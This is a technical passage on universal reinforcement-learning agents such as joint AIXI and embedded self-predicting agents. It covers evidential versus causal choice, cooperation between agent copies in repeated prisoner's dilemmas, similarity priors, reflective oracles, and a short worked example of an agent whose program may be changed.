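Researchers had usually assumed that joint AIXI fails for such reasons, and this assumption motivated reflective AIXI, whose actions do come from a machine in its class. Wyeth and Hutter looked for a proof. They had no useful guarantee about the agent's actions, so they considered the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions. They could then apply Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane's 2011 results about predicting selected bits of a sequence.

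Wyeth and Hutter's negative result concerns an environment that returns the agent's action as its percept. For some infinite sequence of actions, joint AIXI's mixture never settles on predicting these percepts, and the probability it gives to the whole run of correct percepts falls to zero as the run gets longer. AIXI's mixture always gives that run a probability at least as high as the weight of the program that echoes the action. So even if the joint mixture's probabilities are multiplied by a constant, however large, some of them will still be lower than AIXI's. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that the reverse also holds, meaning that the joint mixture sometimes predicts much better than AIXI's, but they do not prove it.

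The probabilities that ξ_U gives to the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1, as in AIXI's mixture. For their positive result, Wyeth and Hutter divide each probability by the sum. Joint AIXI then learns to predict any deterministic environment in AIXI's class that keeps producing percepts, even if an adversary chooses the actions. The proof gives no rate of learning, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends to environments with randomness.

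Together, the two results imply that in the echo environment, the uncorrected mixture keeps giving substantial probability to the sequence ending. It gives little to the wrong percept, because the corrected probability of the right percept approaches 1. For example, it might give 60% to the right percept, 0.1% to the wrong one, and 39.9% to the sequence ending. On Martin and colleagues' interpretation of missing probability, an agent in this situation keeps giving substantial probability to its own death.

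To an agent in a repeated game, an exact copy looks the same as the echo environment, since the copy's move always matches the agent's own. The corrected mixture will therefore learn to predict the copy along the actual history, even though no program computes the copy. It is unknown whether joint AIXI needs the correction. The negative result doesn't prove that joint AIXI behaves badly in any reasonable environment, because its own policy may never produce the sequences that an adversary would choose.

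### Actions the agent almost never takes

Suppose joint AIXI has defected against its copy in every round. It predicts with near certainty that if it defects, the copy will too. But to decide whether to cooperate, it needs to predict what would follow cooperation, and the learning result does not cover an action that it has never taken and does not expect to take.

*Embedded Agency* illustrates the difficulty with a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The agent wants only money, so it should take the $10. But if it knows that it will take the $5, then taking the $10 has probability zero, so the probability of any outcome given that action is 0/0.

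Joint AIXI never divides by zero, because its mixture gives some probability to every action. But when it evaluates an action it almost never takes, its estimate depends on a few hypotheses with tiny weights. Suppose it has taken the $5 every day so far. Among the hypotheses on which it takes the $10 today, one predicts a gain of $10 and another predicts nothing. If the second is one bit shorter, it has twice the weight, so the agent values taking the $10 at only $3.33 and takes the $5 again. This refutes both hypotheses, but tomorrow a similar pair, in which the agent switches a day later, can take their place.

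An agent that reasons by proof can make the same mistake. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of an agent that searches for a proof of what each choice would earn. It takes the $5 if it finds a proof that this earns more, and otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". Suppose P has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true in logic. A proof of P would therefore make P true, and the agent's formal system can verify this reasoning. By Löb's theorem, P then has a proof. An agent that searches for long enough finds this proof and takes the $5, so a longer search does not prevent the mistake.

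AIXI avoids this problem because it never assigns a probability to its current action. The separation of agent and environment therefore keeps AIXI from dismissing the $10, just as it keeps AIXI from treating its move as evidence about a copy.

### Attempts to keep the actions out of the evidence

An agent could use hypotheses that generate both actions and percepts, but update the hypotheses' weights only on the percepts. Each hypothesis would predict what follows an action, but would gain no weight for predicting the agent's actions well. Wyeth and Hutter describe such a mixture in an aside and suggest that it combines causal and evidential reasoning. In the three-hypothesis example, considering cooperation would leave the weights at 40%, 40% and 20%. The agent would therefore expect the copy to cooperate half the time, whichever move the agent made, and would defect. But if one coin flip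 determined both moves within a single hypothesis, that hypothesis's prediction for the copy would still depend on the agent's move.

Ortega's technical report *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (2026) bases an agent that does not maximise reward on the same update rule. The agent draws a hypothesis according to the current weights and takes the action that this hypothesis would generate. Ortega argues that an agent's actions are choices and not evidence. If two programs predict the same responses from the world but different actions by the agent, counting the actions as evidence would favour whichever program happened to match the agent's choice. This would harm Ortega's agent, because an arbitrary early choice would become more likely to recur. The example is less of a problem for joint AIXI, because it uses the hypotheses only to predict percepts, and the two programs predict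 the same percepts.

Ortega also proves a bound on the agent's imitation error. At certain points, chance decides whether the world shows the next action or the agent has to supply it, and the agent doesn't know which beforehand. The target is the action the world would have shown. If the targets are deterministic, the two cases are equally likely, and the world's program has a weight of 2^−100, the expected total number of mistakes is at most about 69. The theorem requires the true world to be one of the agent's hypotheses, which isn't guaranteed when the world contains a second agent of the same kind.

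Random exploration deals with the $5 and $10 bills more directly, because an agent that sometimes takes the $10 learns its value. But exploration also changes what an agent learns about its copy. Suppose two copies both prefer to cooperate, care only about the current round, and each pick a move at random in 10% of rounds. Each then defects in 5% of rounds, and the other cooperates in nearly all of those rounds. The average reward is 4.85 for defecting and 2.85 for cooperating, so an agent that goes by these averages switches to defecting. Once both have switched, defecting averages 2.15 and cooperating 0.15, so neither has a reason to switch back. If the copies shared their random numbers, they would explore in the same rounds and make the same moves, and each would observe a reward of 3 for cooperating and 2 for defecting.

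## Embedded self-predicting agents and cooperation between similar agents

Joint AIXI treats its own action as evidence about a copy's action, but none of its hypotheses can generate its own behaviour. Reflective AIXI can model agents as capable as itself, but it chooses causally and defects. Meulemans and colleagues, who include Hutter, combine the evidential choice rule with a hypothesis class that contains the agent. Their work is the most direct later answer to Yudkowsky's challenge because it addresses both of these problems. It contains definitions, theorems and worked examples but no experiments.

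### A universe that contains the agent

The hypotheses in this framework are "universes", each of which gives a probability to every sequence of alternating actions and percepts. A universe λ has two parts. The first is a policy, λ(a | h), which gives the probability that the agent takes action a after history h. The second is an environment, λ(e | h, a), which gives the probability that percept e follows. AIXI's hypotheses have only the second part.

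The agent gives each universe a starting weight and combines them in a mixture ρ. After every action and every percept, it raises the weights of the universes that predicted it well and lowers the others. The agent's decision rule is fixed, but it starts out uncertain which policy the rule produces and learns this by observing its own actions. Unlike Self-AIXI, it has a single set of weights, so an action can also change the agent's beliefs about the rest of the world.

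Meulemans and colleagues define two main ways of planning with ρ. The best-response agent ignores its self-model, ρ(a | h), and looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted reward under the environment part of the mixture, ρ(e | h, a). Like Self-AIXI, the one-step planner uses its self-model to predict all its actions after the next one. Planners that look k steps ahead lie between these two.

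In both cases, the agent evaluates an action by conditioning on it. If every universe is deterministic, each one fixes everything the agent will do and observe. Conditioning on an action then rules out all universes in which the agent does something else, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected reward across the universes that remain. Meulemans and colleagues describe the agent as acting as if its choice decided which universe it lives in, although the true universe is fixed all along.

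### How two copies find each other out

The main example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which nobody tells the agents that they are copies. The discount factor is zero, so each agent cares only about the current round, and promises of future cooperation and threats of punishment have no effect.

Each agent has a weighted list of deterministic policies. It assigns probability α to both players following the same policy from the list, and probability 1 − α to each following a policy drawn independently. In every universe, the players choose separately given the history, so neither move causes the other.

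Both agents in fact run the same procedure and settle ties in the same way, so their moves always match. Let m be the total weight of the policies that would have made the moves so far. If the opponent is a copy, one such policy explains both players' moves. If it is not, both draws have to come from this group. The probability c that the opponent is a copy is therefore

$$c=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,m}$$

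Each matching round can only lower m, so c never falls. The opponent's chance of cooperating is higher by exactly c if the agent cooperates than if it defects. With the payoffs used here, the agent cooperates when c is above 2/3. Meulemans and colleagues use payoffs of 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 3 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator, which lowers the threshold to 1/2.

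Suppose α is 1/3 and 10% of the policies, by weight, keep defecting as long as the opponent defects. In each of the first few rounds, the remaining policies split evenly between cooperating and defecting, whatever has happened before. The table shows how the agent's beliefs and choices develop.

| Round | Probability that the opponent is a copy | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
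| **1** | 33% | 1.90 | 2.90 |
| **2** | 48% | 2.07 | 2.64 |
| **3** | 61% | 2.23 | 2.41 |
| **4** | 70% | 2.34 | 2.24 |
| **5** | 90% | 2.85 | 2.15 |

Both agents defect for three rounds, then cooperate from round 4 onward. Meulemans and colleagues assume a list of policies long enough to include ones like this, so each agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth.

Cooperation fails if α is too low. As long as both players defect, m cannot fall below the 10% of policies that always answer defection with defection. Two independent players of this kind would produce the same history as two copies, so further rounds of defection eventually stop being evidence. If m∞ is the weight of such policies, the agents end up cooperating only if

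$$\alpha>\frac{2m_\infty}{1+2m_\infty}$$

which is 1/6 in this example. With the payoffs of Meulemans and colleagues, the factors of 2 disappear and the threshold is 1/11. If α is 10%, the probability of facing a copy levels off at about 53%. The agents then defect forever with the payoffs used here, but with the other payoffs they would eventually cooperate.

### Equilibria in which a deviation is evidence

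Mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium of this game, because a player gains 2 by defecting while the other's strategy stays the same. Meulemans and colleagues define two new kinds of equilibrium in which a player who considers deviating may also revise what it expects of the other player.

In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response, in the evidential sense, to its own beliefs, and those beliefs give the correct probability to everything that can happen when the agents follow their policies.

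If both players always cooperate, an agent with correct beliefs gives its own defection a probability of zero, so the probability of any outcome given that it defects is 0/0, which is undefined. Meulemans and colleagues define this probability as a limit. Suppose an agent gives mutual cooperation a probability of 1 − ε and mutual defection a probability of ε. For any ε above zero, the agent expects the other player to defect whenever the agent itself defects. If it keeps this expectation as ε shrinks to zero, it expects a payoff of 3 from cooperating and 2 from defecting, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

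Whether the agent cooperates depends on the choice of limit. If the remaining probability ε went to the outcome in which the agent defects alone, defecting would be worth 5 and the agent would not cooperate. Both sets of beliefs describe mutual cooperation perfectly, so the agents cannot learn which is right from what they observe while cooperating.

An embedded equilibrium replaces these private beliefs with a "dependency distribution", which describes how the players' policies are tied to each other. For example, a designer may have given all agents the same parameters, or the players may be relatives who share genes. A player uses the true probabilities of what accompanies a move if that move sometimes occurs in actual play, and the dependency distribution if it never does. Mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium if, under the dependency distribution, a player who defects has at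 least a 2/3 chance of meeting defection.

| | Expected response to a move that never occurs in play | Both cooperate | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nash equilibrium** | The other player's strategy stays the same | No | Yes |
| **Subjective embedded equilibrium** | Whatever the agent's own beliefs imply | Yes, with suitable beliefs | Yes, with suitable beliefs |
| **Embedded equilibrium, exact copies** | The other player makes the same move | Yes | No |
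| **Embedded equilibrium, unrelated players** | The other player's strategy stays the same | No | Yes |

Game theorists already had a solution concept for players whose moves are correlated. In a correlated equilibrium, a device sends each player a private recommendation, and no player gains by ignoring it. This doesn't produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because a player told to cooperate can defect without changing the other player's recommendation, and so gains by defecting.

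Cooperation in an embedded equilibrium is fragile when moves are partly random. Suppose two copies each cooperate 99% of the time, with independent errors. Because defection occurs in actual play, the true probabilities apply, and the other player cooperates 99% of the time even when a player defects. Defecting is therefore worth 4.97 and cooperating 2.97, so these strategies are not an equilibrium under any dependency distribution, however similar the players are.

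Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded best-response agents approach a subjective embedded equilibrium in infinitely repeated games if their beliefs contain a grain of truth. The proof requires each agent to know its own payoffs and see every move. If the agents also have the same beliefs, their play comes close to that of an embedded equilibrium.

They prove a similar result for agents with private observations and unknown rewards, but in that setting any set of deterministic policies can be a subjective embedded equilibrium if the agents hold suitable beliefs, such as that any deviation brings disaster. Leike and Hutter found the same problem with AIXI's unlucky priors. Agents that converge to such an equilibrium may therefore still defect forever.

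In this more general setting, agents that treat themselves as separate from their environment can reach the same outcomes. Meulemans and colleagues show this with an agent that assigns probability α to its environment copying its current move. The agent cooperates when α is above the same threshold, even though its belief is false. Two AIXIs can come to cooperate through this mistake.

Meulemans and colleagues think a large α is easier to justify for a universe with two identical agents than for an "ad-hoc" copying environment. But the copying program is also very short, so simplicity supports that false hypothesis as well. The true hypothesis of two identical agents should have an advantage when the players have different roles, as in the game of dividing 10 points, because the agent could use its self-model to predict a similar opponent. The worked examples of cooperation do not test this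 because they all use the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players have the same role.

### Similarity in bits

The framework measures how closely an agent and its environment are related according to the agent's prior. For a universe λ made up of policy π and environment ν, the degree of similarity is

$$S(\lambda)=\log_2\frac{w(\lambda)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}$$

Here w(λ) is the weight of the universe, w(π) is the total weight of universes in which the agent follows π, and w(ν) is the total weight of universes with environment ν. If policy and environment are independent under the prior, S is zero.

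In the repeated game, the environment is the opponent's policy. Suppose a policy has a weight of 2^−10 on the list and α is 1/3. A universe in which both players follow this policy then has a similarity of about 8.4 bits. A universe with two different policies has a similarity of about −0.6 bits, because the prior makes such combinations less likely than if the policies were independent.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that if S is zero for every universe, the embedded agent behaves exactly like an agent with separate mixtures. Otherwise, S affects how quickly the agent can learn. The usual upper bound on an agent's total prediction error is S bits lower with the joint prior than with separate ones. The actual error can be far below this upper bound, so this does not prove that the joint prior predicts better in any particular universe. But its predictions are at least as good on average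 over universes drawn from the joint prior.

With a Solomonoff prior, similarity becomes a question of how well a computer can compress the agent and its environment together. If K is the length of the shortest program for something, then roughly

$$S(\lambda)\approx K(\pi)+K(\nu)-K(\lambda)+\text{constant}$$

For instance, the agent's policy might take 100 bits to describe and an environment with a similar opponent 110 bits. If a 115-bit program can produce both by storing the shared part once, the similarity is about 95 bits, apart from the constant. Because K depends only on behaviour, two programs with different text but the same behaviour count as identical, whereas CliqueBot, which compares source code, would treat them as different.

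The main theorem on similarity is that a Solomonoff prior over universes always links policies and environments, whichever universal computer defines the program lengths. For any number of bits, some policy and some environment have a similarity greater than that number. The idea of the proof is to build both from the same long, complicated subroutine, which the universe's program then has to include only once. A more general version of the theorem requires that an observer be able to recover what the subroutine does from the behaviour of the finished programs. Shared code that doesn't affect behaviour wouldn't count, because a shorter program could leave it out.

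A high degree of similarity does not guarantee cooperation, which depends on whether the shared information concerns the agents' moves. Suppose two agents share 1,000 bits of behaviour unrelated to the game, and independent coin flips fix their moves in advance. Their similarity is about 1,000 bits, but neither agent's move is evidence about the other's. Now suppose the only possible policies are always cooperating and always defecting, both equally likely, and the agents are certain to be copies. Their similarity is 1 bit, and they cooperate. If they might not be copies, an average similarity of 0.35 bits is enough, since it corresponds to the 5/6 chance of matching moves that an evidential reasoner needs.

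### A predictor among its own hypotheses

The convergence theorems require that the agent's own universe be among its hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues meet this requirement for a universal agent in two ways. The first extends reflective oracles from environments to universes. A machine with access to the oracle can then carry out the agent's planning, so a universe that contains one or more such agents is among the hypotheses.

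The second is a new device, the "reflective universal inductor". It answers queries about the agent's whole mixture, whereas a reflective oracle answers queries about individual machines. Given a history h, a bit b and a fraction p, it determines whether the mixture gives b a probability above p after h. The mixture averages over machines that can make such queries, so the answers have to be consistent with the behaviour they cause. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent set of answers exists for every suitable prior. As with reflective oracles, the device may randomise when the probability is exactly p.

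The inductor does not assign outputs to machines that run forever, so its probabilities can sum to less than one, as in Solomonoff induction. The missing probability can represent the chance that the universe, including the agent, ceases to exist. This approach has two drawbacks. All agents must use the same prior, while reflective oracles allow different ones. Each machine must also compute a limit on its number of queries before it produces each bit, which rules out exact planning over an infinite future.

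Agents that use the inductor therefore plan approximately, over a limited number of steps. They approach a subjective equilibrium if the number of steps grows without limit and the errors shrink to zero, but they may not if the number of steps stays fixed. Meulemans and colleagues construct a computable environment and a universal computer for which an agent with a fixed number of steps never approaches a best response, even though the truth is among the hypotheses it considers.

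The same construction applies to Self-AIXI, contradicting the conjecture of Catt and colleagues that Self-AIXI avoids harmful traps in all but exotic cases. Meulemans and colleagues note that Wyeth pointed out this failure at about the same time, though without a rigorous proof.

These results show that universal agents can predict themselves and one another consistently, but not that two of them will cooperate. The agents approach the equilibrium that allows almost any behaviour when rewards are unknown. The cooperation in the worked example comes from its much simpler prior.

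### What the prior and the choice rule contribute

The result depends on the evidential rule. If an agent with the same prior treated its actions as interventions, it would update its weights only on percepts and would defect in every round, even with α close to 1.

Meulemans and colleagues choose the evidential rule because it opens new ways to cooperate and because it suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities. The first reason will not persuade anyone who thinks that cooperating with a copy is a mistake. They also argue that treating an action as an intervention makes sense only for an agent outside the system it models, whereas an embedded agent's decision is part of the universe's ordinary course. A causal reasoner could accept this description and still ask what the agent's action brings about, so the argument does not settle the older dispute between evidential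 and causal reasoning.

They compare their agent with functional decision theory, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's later version of the decision-procedure rule. That theory requires an account of what would happen if a fixed procedure produced a different output, and nobody has defined this satisfactorily. The embedded agent avoids the problem because it is uncertain which policy it is running, so it can condition on its action. But it cooperates for any correlation in its prior, whatever the cause. It could therefore cooperate with the machine that relies on a blood test, whereas the decision-procedure rule defects against that machine.

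The prior is also essential. Meulemans and colleagues argue that simplicity supports a large α, because a universe with two identical agents has roughly half the description length of one with two different agents of similar complexity. This is right for any particular pair. If each policy takes 100 bits, a universe with two copies has about 2^100 times the weight of a universe with one particular pair of different policies. However, the second agent could have any of up to about 2^100 different policies of that length, and α depends on the total weight of all these universes. α therefore depends on the difference in bits between specifying "use this policy twice" and "add a second policy", which may be small.

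The shorter description helps more once play begins. If both agents repeatedly make the same complicated sequence of moves, few policies fit, m becomes tiny, and each agent soon becomes confident that the other is a copy. Permanent defection is very simple behaviour, so it provides little evidence that the other agent is a copy. Agents that always defect are therefore the least likely to find a reason to switch to cooperation.

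Under these assumptions, the example yields a new result: two agents can work out from their moves, without reading each other's code, that they are copies, and the prior determines when they start to cooperate.

### Agents that are only similar

The prior in the example allows only for exact copies and unrelated players, so a small difference between the agents can prevent cooperation. Suppose two agents are identical except that one starts with α at 1/3 and the other at 1/4. The first is ready to cooperate in round 4 but the second only in round 5, so the first cooperates alone in round 4 and gets 0. Both then permanently rule out the copy hypothesis and keep defecting, although either would have ended up cooperating with an exact copy of itself. A single error by one of two exact copies would have the same effect.

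The framework allows broader priors, such as a Solomonoff prior, that include universes in which the agents share most of their decision procedure but differ in details. The theorems do not establish how much cooperation would survive under such a prior. The agent would have to learn which differences matter for the current move, and it could not infer this from the overall degree of similarity.

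In the example, the correlation also survives learning, even though an agent that has cooperated for a long time becomes almost certain that it will cooperate again. The agent's own policy comes from the same list whether or not the opponent is a copy, so a defection by the agent is equally unlikely in both cases. If the agent defects, its confidence that it faces a copy therefore stays the same, and it still expects a copy to defect too.

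The result depends on the policies being deterministic. Suppose the agent also considers it possible that both players normally cooperate but sometimes make independent errors. If it defected, that could mean either that both copies had switched to defection or that it had made an independent error. In the second case, the other player would almost certainly cooperate. The agent keeps cooperating only if it considers a joint switch at least about twice as likely as a lone error.

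With random exploration, such errors actually occur, which can lead even exact copies to defect. Yet some exploration may be necessary, because an embedded agent can persuade itself never to deviate. It may believe that deviating causes harm and would also be evidence that it lives in a universe with low rewards. Meulemans and colleagues leave it to future work to adapt Thompson sampling and other exploration methods.

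The agents also have to share an oracle, which Meulemans and colleagues describe as a form of "precomputed consistency". They would like to replace it with a way for agents to come to predict each other without a common source of answers.

They suggest that the theory may apply to AI agents built on the same foundation model, a large model that is trained on broad data and can predict both observations and actions. Such agents share much of their structure. But they don't learn by exact Bayesian updating, and their hypotheses probably won't include the true universe. It is not yet known how well the benefits would hold up under these approximations.

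### When the agent's own policy can change

A universe can directly represent a change to the agent's program, with a policy part that produces the old program's actions before the change and the new program's afterwards. The self-model can therefore predict the change, whereas AIXI can represent it only as a world that stops responding to its actions.

Whether this prediction affects the agent's decision depends on how it plans. In the ten-round example, a safe action earns 1 and pressing the button earns 2, but with probability q, pressing it installs a program that earns nothing in the remaining nine rounds. The one-step planner uses its self-model to predict its actions in the later rounds. If it expects to play safe as long as its program survives, pressing is worth 11 − 9q, as it was for AIXI, and playing safe is worth 10, so it leaves the button alone if q is above 1/9.

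The best-response agent ignores its self-model and plans to take the safe action in round 2. The new program would never take that action, so taking it would prove that the old program was still running. Conditional on its own plan, the agent therefore expects a reward of 1 in each of the nine remaining rounds. It values pressing the button at 11 and playing safe at 10, so it presses the button for any q below 1. A planner that looks two steps ahead makes the same mistake, because it also chooses the action in round 2 without considering whether it will still be in control.

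The evidential rule makes the agent more reckless than AIXI in this case. Treating its move as evidence gives the agent a reason to cooperate in the copy game, but here it treats a future action as evidence that it will still be able to choose that action. If the universe represented the change as AIXI does, with the agent still choosing actions that no longer have any effect, the mistake would disappear and the value of pressing would again be 11 − 9q.

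Meulemans and colleagues list self-modification among the open problems of embedded agency, in particular how an agent can improve its own decision procedure or change its goals while remaining faithful to the goals of its earlier version.
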